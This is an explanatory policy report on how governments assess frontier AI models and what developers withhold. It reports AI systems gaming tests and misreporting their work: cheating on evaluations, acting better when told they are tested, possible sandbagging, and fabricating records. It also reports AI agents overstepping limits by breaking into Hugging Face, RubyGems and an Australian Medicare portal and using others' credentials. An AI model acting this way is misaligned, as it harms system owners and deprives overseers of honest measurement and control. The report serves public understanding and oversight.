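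Some models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The pseudonymous researcher spent a couple of days on the work, covered one task and called the work very tentative, but the difference between the two versions is large.

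A model can also mistake reality for a test. AISI investigated an incident from August 2026 in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press a real person into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The model attacked just as often, and justified this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook simulated targets for real ones. AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards letting the model continue its task. If that is right, a model's remark that it is in a test may sometimes be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause.

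A model that recognises that it is being tested for a capability might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Its score would still be a lower bound on its ability, but its real ability could be much higher. Testers with white-box access (to weights and activations as well as outputs) can look for signs of this awareness inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or removing activation patterns linked to awareness. Outsiders who can only prompt a closed model and read its answers cannot inspect or alter its activations.

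### When the measurement breaks down

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

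GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
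|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts a 12-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57% if they discard those attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success. A tester would estimate a 50% time horizon below 12 hours from the first figure and above 12 hours from the other two.

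None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared.

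METR was also close to the limit of what its tasks can measure, and an estimate of 270 hours lies far outside the range in which it considers them reliable. AISI has the same problem with its narrow cyber tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

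Faulty tasks can make a model's score too high or too low. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, included a task with flaws that let a model reach the target without doing the intended work, and Fable 5.2 exploited them in a trial by peralice. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the model receives a real bug report from a public software project, and a fixed set of automatic tests checks its repair. If those tests require a detail that the bug report never mentioned, they will reject a good repair that lacks it.

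Public tasks carry a further risk, contamination, in which the questions or answers end up in a model's training data. For example, the fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public. If a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks itself and has memorised the answers to 20 others, it will score 70, and no one could tell from the score that 20 answers were memorised. Contamination and undetected cheating are exceptions to the rule that a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. New, secret tasks reduce the problem, but a foreign government can't check a model's training data if the developer keeps it private.

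Better behaviour in a test may not settle what a model will do either. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

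### How two governments can disagree in good faith

Suppose State B has a new model and lets State A test it, and both governments report their results honestly. State A gives the model 2.5 million tokens per task and reports that it can handle cyber tasks of about 2 hours. State B uses a limit of 50 million tokens and reports 14 hours. AISI obtained both figures for the best recent models, so honest tests of the same model can differ this much when their token limits differ.

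Chance can produce a similar disagreement. In a later round of AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six with one between about 26% and 88%. Two laboratories testing the same model could therefore easily get these two results.

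State A and State B might also be testing different versions of a model under the same name. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI received could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. If State A had tested the first version and State B the newer one, they would have disagreed about whether the model could complete the attack.

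Each government might suspect the other of choosing a test to suit its interests. A state that wants to export a model benefits from a low estimate of the model's dangers, while a rival that wants to restrict it benefits from a high one. Each can give a technical justification for any budget, scaffold or scoring rule it chooses, so the other cannot infer a motive from the choice alone.

Agreeing on a method in advance would help. AISI recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget, rather than a single score, which would make the difference between 2 and 14 hours easy to explain. The United Nations' scientific panel has called for common standards and stronger independent evaluation, according to UN News (2026). But a fixed public test is easier for models to recognise and for developers to train on, deliberately or not. Governments would probably need a shared method with secret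 tasks that are replaced regularly, and they would have to trust whoever wrote the tasks.

### The warnings that tests have given

All these problems weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones. A single genuine success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, even if nobody knows how the model did it or how much more it could do. AISI's cyber tests gave governments several such warnings in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

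AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the work and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Its median run cost $168.

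The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, and a fault in the network's setup gave them more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had no security team to respond to the attack and lacked one of the usual Windows protections, and that the models had a narrow goal. The results therefore do not show that the models could break into any well-run company. But if GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position, the setup fault does not explain why it failed while the newer models succeeded. Comparing models under identical conditions can reveal a large change even when the conditions are unrealistic.

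Tests can also help developers correct behaviour. After incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests made its behaviour safer in real use. This is the company's own account, but it supports building tests from real incidents instead of invented ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes methods that go beyond fixed tests, including monitoring models in use and adversarial searches for faults. Infobae reports that auditing agents with large computing budgets found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

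Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on the Zero Energy results before they had been fully explained. It said they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

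## What AI companies know and governments do not

The UK AI Security Institute could run its Zero Energy tests because it had access to the models with their safeguards switched off. Few governments have that access, and even a government that can test a model learns only part of what the developer knows about it.

### What only the developer sees

Developers know what they trained a model on and what they left out. A model that won't explain how to grow a virus may never have learned how, or it may have learned how but also been trained to refuse. Attackers can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording their requests, but they need expertise of their own to supply knowledge the model lacks. The developer's training records would be strong evidence of which explanation is right, but an outside assessor has to guess from the model's answers.

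Training methods can also indicate risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. One research model drove most of the attack, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. An assessor who knew about this training before the attack could have tested how a group of such agents responds to obstacles.

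Developers publish some test results and keep others private. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it had results from thousands of hours of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations among the testers, and reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. A government that took no part in the testing cannot judge how skilled the attackers were, how close they came to a universal jailbreak, or which narrower methods worked.

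Companies also use models that they have not released. The research model in the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, but only a few OpenAI employees used it and the company did not intend it for public release. A government that had tested every OpenAI product would not have found it. Internal models may also have abilities months before products do, so an assessor who sees only products would learn of those abilities late.

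Usage logs are the developer's record of what people ask a model and what its agents do. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. A test might show that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, but only the logs can show whether attackers make ten attempts a month or ten million. Without the logs, an assessor can estimate the safeguard's failure rate but not how much harm results.

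The logs also record near misses. A company may find that an agent guessed a password and reached a server it should not have reached, but did no damage. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses because they are far more common than crashes. When an AI company finds one, it may be that no one else knows it happened, not even the server's owner.

### Why companies keep it to themselves

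AI companies are known to withhold information from governments partly to protect trade secrets. If a rival learned how OpenAI trains its agents, it could copy the method, and OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

Security is another reason to withhold information, and governments sometimes have the same concern. Describing a flaw in a server helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, the agency's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. Giving a regulator access to a model also creates another place from which someone might steal or misuse it. In May 2026 a journalist asked the European Commission how it would guard against this if it received access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. Its spokesperson offered no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate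 AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Companies also face liability, so one that volunteers a full account of a failure may be providing evidence against itself. Hugging Face had already reported the July break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By September, California's attorney general and a coalition of Republican state attorneys general were investigating, according to *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a 24 Chasa report in Bulgarian based on Politico.

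These reasons are not equally strong grounds for refusing to tell a government in confidence. A regulator can keep a trade secret, at least in principle, and the security concern mostly ends once the flaw is fixed. Fear of liability remains, and it is strongest for the most serious incidents, which are the ones governments most need to hear about.

### What the law makes them disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale, must also test their models adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents, as Arab48's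 *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. Only the training summary has to be public. The documentation goes to regulators and business customers, so a government outside the EU learns little from it.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was also due to gain 38 staff and a whistleblower channel, and that the Commission may interview company employees during investigations.

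Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. One set asked how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The heading was "Simple request for information", but the law requires such a request to set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

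The Commission has not published the list of who received its requests. Receiving one does not mean the Commission has found that the recipient broke the law. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that officials were still reviewing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, spoke publicly about the requests that month. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

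American AI rules come largely from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models in internal use, so the law covers some of what product tests miss. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Under both laws the reports go to an American state, and neither law requires a company to tell a foreign government that one of its agents has entered that government's computers. California's definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover an agent that reads a few files on a foreign server.

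The European Commission holds that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers reach when a model still in testing causes harm. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. A model that escapes from a test may never have been placed on the market.

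The Act also requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it doesn't make quite clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer break-ins before the public heard of them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch's (2026) *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the Hugging Face breach was serious enough to require a report, but that future incidents may not be.

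Both doubts concern what happens inside companies before a model goes on sale, when governments depend most on what companies choose to tell them.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

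| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody in the Australian government |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | No change, as the email goes unnoticed |
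| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | Security staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team passes on the news | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
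| 24 September | The government makes the breach public | Everyone |

The agent entered the portal 83 days before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to pass the information on. The Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office and the institute it had set up to understand AI risks. The institute seems to have been told at that late stage because an adviser to the minister asked whether anyone had contacted it, adding that people would want to know when it was told.

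A reporting law can shorten the 29 days, but it can shorten the 54 only if it also requires companies to search their records. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. Another company could avoid finding a similar breach by not searching, and its record would then look cleaner to outsiders than OpenAI's.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia could test part of that claim, and its security team checked the portal's logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. The team could not learn from those logs why the agent had accessed the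 portal or what other systems it had accessed. OpenAI's review had identified activity on several Australian government websites and services, so Australia needed the company's records to learn how far the incident extended.

### Hugging Face and RubyGems

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, which began on 11 July. The AI agents planted malicious code in a dataset, used it to take control of a machine, and stole credentials for the company's cloud services. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was.

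OpenAI also didn't know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face that day about the announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack inside its own network, connected it to its cyber tests, and began cancelling the credentials that the agents had used. Some of those belonged to Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

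Hugging Face knew about the damage, and OpenAI held the agents' records. The two were linked only when someone made a routine request about passwords, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. If a company's agents breached a ministry in a rival country, such a request might never be made. The ministry would have logs of a skilled attack from foreign machines and could easily mistake it for the work of a hostile state.

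OpenAI later had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the event, but asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

RubyGems waited longest to learn whose agents were involved. It stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI confirmed only in September that its agents had been involved. It said they had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. That may well be true, but RubyGems had no way of checking it. If RubyGems had known in May that the agents were OpenAI's, then OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Australian government might all have been on their guard by June.

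By late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had all reported similar cases. The number of cases a company reports depends on how hard it looked and how much it chose to disclose, so that number is a poor basis for ranking companies.

### What one state can see and another cannot

The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. The Panel found that expertise in testing models is concentrated in the same places as the computing power, which leaves most UN members dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

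Many of these states have had little say in the rules either. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The UN has since set up the Panel, whose members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda. The Panel gives more countries a voice in the science, but it doesn't provide them with laboratories.

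Wealth and legal powers do not guarantee access to AI models either. In May 2026 the EU had the AI Act but no frontier developer of its own. After four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments that spring, the Commission still had no access to it. Only Britain's institute had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder. OpenAI, by contrast, had voluntarily offered the Commission access to one of its models. The Commission has since begun building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it was still discussing them with the companies in September.

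A government can also cut off other countries' access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

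Taken literally, the order covered the British testers who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic has released newer Fable models since, but any government whose risk assessments rely on an American model now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access.

Unusually, the company also lacked information. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed the government had learned of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same. Officials may have known something they didn't share. Other governments had less information than either side because they could neither see the evidence nor try the model.

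### Whether open weights close the gap

Some of this dependence disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help fight off OpenAI's agents. A government that distrusts both the United States and China can rely more on a model running on its own computers than on either country's assurances.

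The AI Act treats openness as a partial substitute for disclosure. As Arab48 explains, it exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not from the duties on copyright and training summaries. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, which seems right because a model's weights don't reveal what the developer's tests found or what has gone wrong in use.

A government also cannot learn about one company's closed models by studying another company's open weights. If it downloaded every open model in the world, it still could not examine Mythos or the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Open weights give only partial information even about the company that publishes them. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so a foreign laboratory can test Kimi as thoroughly as its budget allows. But the laboratory would still depend on Moonshot to learn what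 the company's agents did during training and which unreleased model the company is using now.

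## How fast development makes assessments out of date

Evidence about AI takes time to collect, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. Even a government with full access to a company's models and records could write a thorough assessment and find a year later that few people still use the models it covers.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting before evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late to act. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by 75 experts, said that policymakers must judge how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, seems to have introduced the phrase "evidence dilemma" for this problem. It warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that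 waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce a risk if capabilities leapt suddenly.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted that definition in full, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave the dilemma as its reason for existing, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the phrase in July 2026. These endorsements are not wholly independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the international reports and co-chairs the Panel.

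The 2025 definition gave equal space to the risks of acting too early and acting too late. In the Panel's later version, policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time that evidence exists, it may be too late to act. This version omits the risk of acting too early, which opponents of AI regulation often consider the bigger problem.

### What changes while an assessment is under way

If a measured capability doubles every d months and an assessment takes T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during the assessment. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, and more recent estimates from AISI and Anthropic are close to four months.

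| Months between evidence and decision | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 | 35 times | 512 times |

Suppose testers find that the best model can complete two-hour tasks in half of its attempts. If these trends hold, the best model a year later will complete tasks of about 7 to 16 hours with the same success rate. After three years the range is 70 to 1,000 hours, which is too wide to plan around.

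Recorded growth over a single year has also varied with the measure. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October update to the first report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that the 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months. Four months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that the length of tasks agents could complete reliably had grown from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, a roughly threefold rise that is closer to the seven-month doubling trend.

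These figures measure the length of tasks a model can finish, and doubling that length does not make the model twice as dangerous. A risk might stay the same for several doublings, then rise sharply when a model can finish the one step that most attackers could not complete. The figures also come mainly from software tasks. Bengio and colleagues thought similar trends might apply in other fields, but considered the evidence there less robust.

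Findings that models cannot yet do something go out of date fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. People stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face within days, so it does not contradict that finding. But nobody could safely apply a conclusion about 2025 models to the models that carried out the attack. A finding that a model can do something dangerous lasts longer, because the model's successors usually can too.

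### How long the yardsticks last

The tests that assessors use to measure progress also go out of date. The first three rows below use figures from the Panel. The fourth comes from QbitAI's report on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The fifth comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely.

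| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science | 36% in 2023 | about 95% in 2026 | about 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert questions | 8% | 45% | 16 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 | under 18 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (the hardest) | about 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
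| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | under 6 months |

The comparison for Tier 4 is rough because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026 and the set shrank from 50 problems to 43. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold. On the same day, it reached 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, which left the test almost no room to measure further improvement under that setup.

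When the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is more capable. The Panel reports that testers are moving to simulated environments in which models carry out tasks, but that these cost more to build than a quiz and few organisations have invested enough in them. Models solved even AISI's Zero Energy network within the year. If negotiators wrote a particular test into a treaty, they would probably have to replace it several times while the treaty was in force.

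AI systems' test scores may rise much faster than their practical effects. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low and that overall employment and wages had changed little. An assessment of AI's effect on a country's labour market may therefore stay accurate for longer than a table of test results.

### Whether progress is speeding up

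Some measures show no recent acceleration. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, found that the best score began rising faster in 2024 but has since climbed at a fairly constant rate of about 14 or 15 points a year. This weakens the claim that progress keeps accelerating, but assessments can go out of date without any acceleration, and the formula above assumes a constant doubling time.

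Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

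If growth in task length slowed to one doubling every two years, task length would grow by a factor of only 1.4 between yearly reports, and yearly reports might be good enough. Governments have to choose how often to assess AI without knowing whether growth will slow that much.

### How long agreements take

The best systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. International agreements can take even longer, because rival governments first have to be willing to talk.

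The United States and China agreed in 2023 to hold government talks on AI. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and later set the next round for November 2026, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a report from China's state broadcaster. In those 30 months, a measure that doubled every seven months would have grown about 20-fold, and one that doubled every four months about 180-fold. The two presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. After meeting Xi on 19 November 2026, Trump announced that they would "do some joint guardrails". China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

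Treaties and technical standards can take about two years or longer even when the parties cooperate. The United States and Russia announced negotiations on New START in April 2009, signed it a year later and brought it into force in February 2011. That was quick for an arms treaty, and the two sides were replacing an earlier one whose methods they already knew. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

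Governments can move faster after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 nearly led to nuclear war, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had no quick way to communicate. They signed a hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by August. But they only had to agree on how to send messages, not on how dangerous any weapon was.

A single government can also revise its own guidance regularly without a rival's consent, as China has. It issued an AI safety framework in September 2024 and an expanded version a year later, which added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, according to NDTV's *Explained*. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that version 3.0 followed in September 2026 with an updated classification of risks.

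### The cost of acting too early or too late

| | The danger proves serious | The danger proves slight |
|---|---|---|
| States act on early evidence | They reduce the harm if they chose the right rule, but a poor rule gives false reassurance | They give up benefits for nothing, and a useless rule may stay in force for years |
| States wait for firm evidence | The harm may come first, and some remedies may no longer be possible | They avoid a needless cost |

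People who fear premature rules want strong evidence first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) is sceptical of this position but accepts that evidence is indispensable. It quotes 17 authors who argue that a "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Their argument still allows a lower standard for measures that commit governments to less. A duty to report test results is much easier to reverse than a ban on training, so governments could reasonably adopt it on weaker evidence. Reporting would also give them some of the evidence they lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures meant to generate evidence faster.

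How long to wait also depends on whether the harm or the evidence is likely to come first. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit, the harm would cost 50, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 1. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government loses 50 if the harm comes before the evidence, or pays 1 if the evidence comes first and it adopts the rule in time. If q is the chance that a real danger does its harm before the evidence arrives, the expected cost of waiting is:

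0.1 × (50q + 1 − q)

The average loss from waiting is about 0.6 when q is 10%, which makes waiting better than acting, and about 2.6 when q is 50%, which makes it worse. Waiting and acting are equally good when q is about 18%. Faster development can therefore justify earlier action even without new evidence about whether the danger is real.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the rule works perfectly. If the rule prevented only half the harm, acting early would be better only when q was above about 38%. A government that doubts it can write a good rule has a sound reason to wait longer, though not indefinitely.

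### Rules that take effect when a model reaches a set capability

An if-then commitment lets governments or companies agree on a response before they agree on a forecast. They might decide, for example, that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, its developer must restrict access to it. Someone who doubts that models will ever reach that level can accept the rule because they don't expect it to apply.

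In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain commitments of this kind. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model crosses one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether such practices work. The Panel adds that companies define their own thresholds, with no standard tests or external verification. A company can therefore change a threshold when a model is close to reaching it.

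The first *International AI Safety Report* described some rules that require safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. When tests are inconclusive, a developer can release the model under the first kind of rule but not under the second. The first kind could therefore let a dangerous model through, while the second could block many harmless ones, since testers often cannot rule a danger out.

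The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose two governments decide that a model able to complete 40-hour cyber tasks would need strict safeguards, which take six months to put in place. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow 2.8-fold in those six months, so work on the safeguards has to begin when models can complete tasks of about 14 hours. The threshold must be lower still to allow for the interval between tests, because a model could cross it just after a test.

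| Interval between tests | Longest time from crossing the threshold to having safeguards | Threshold needed |
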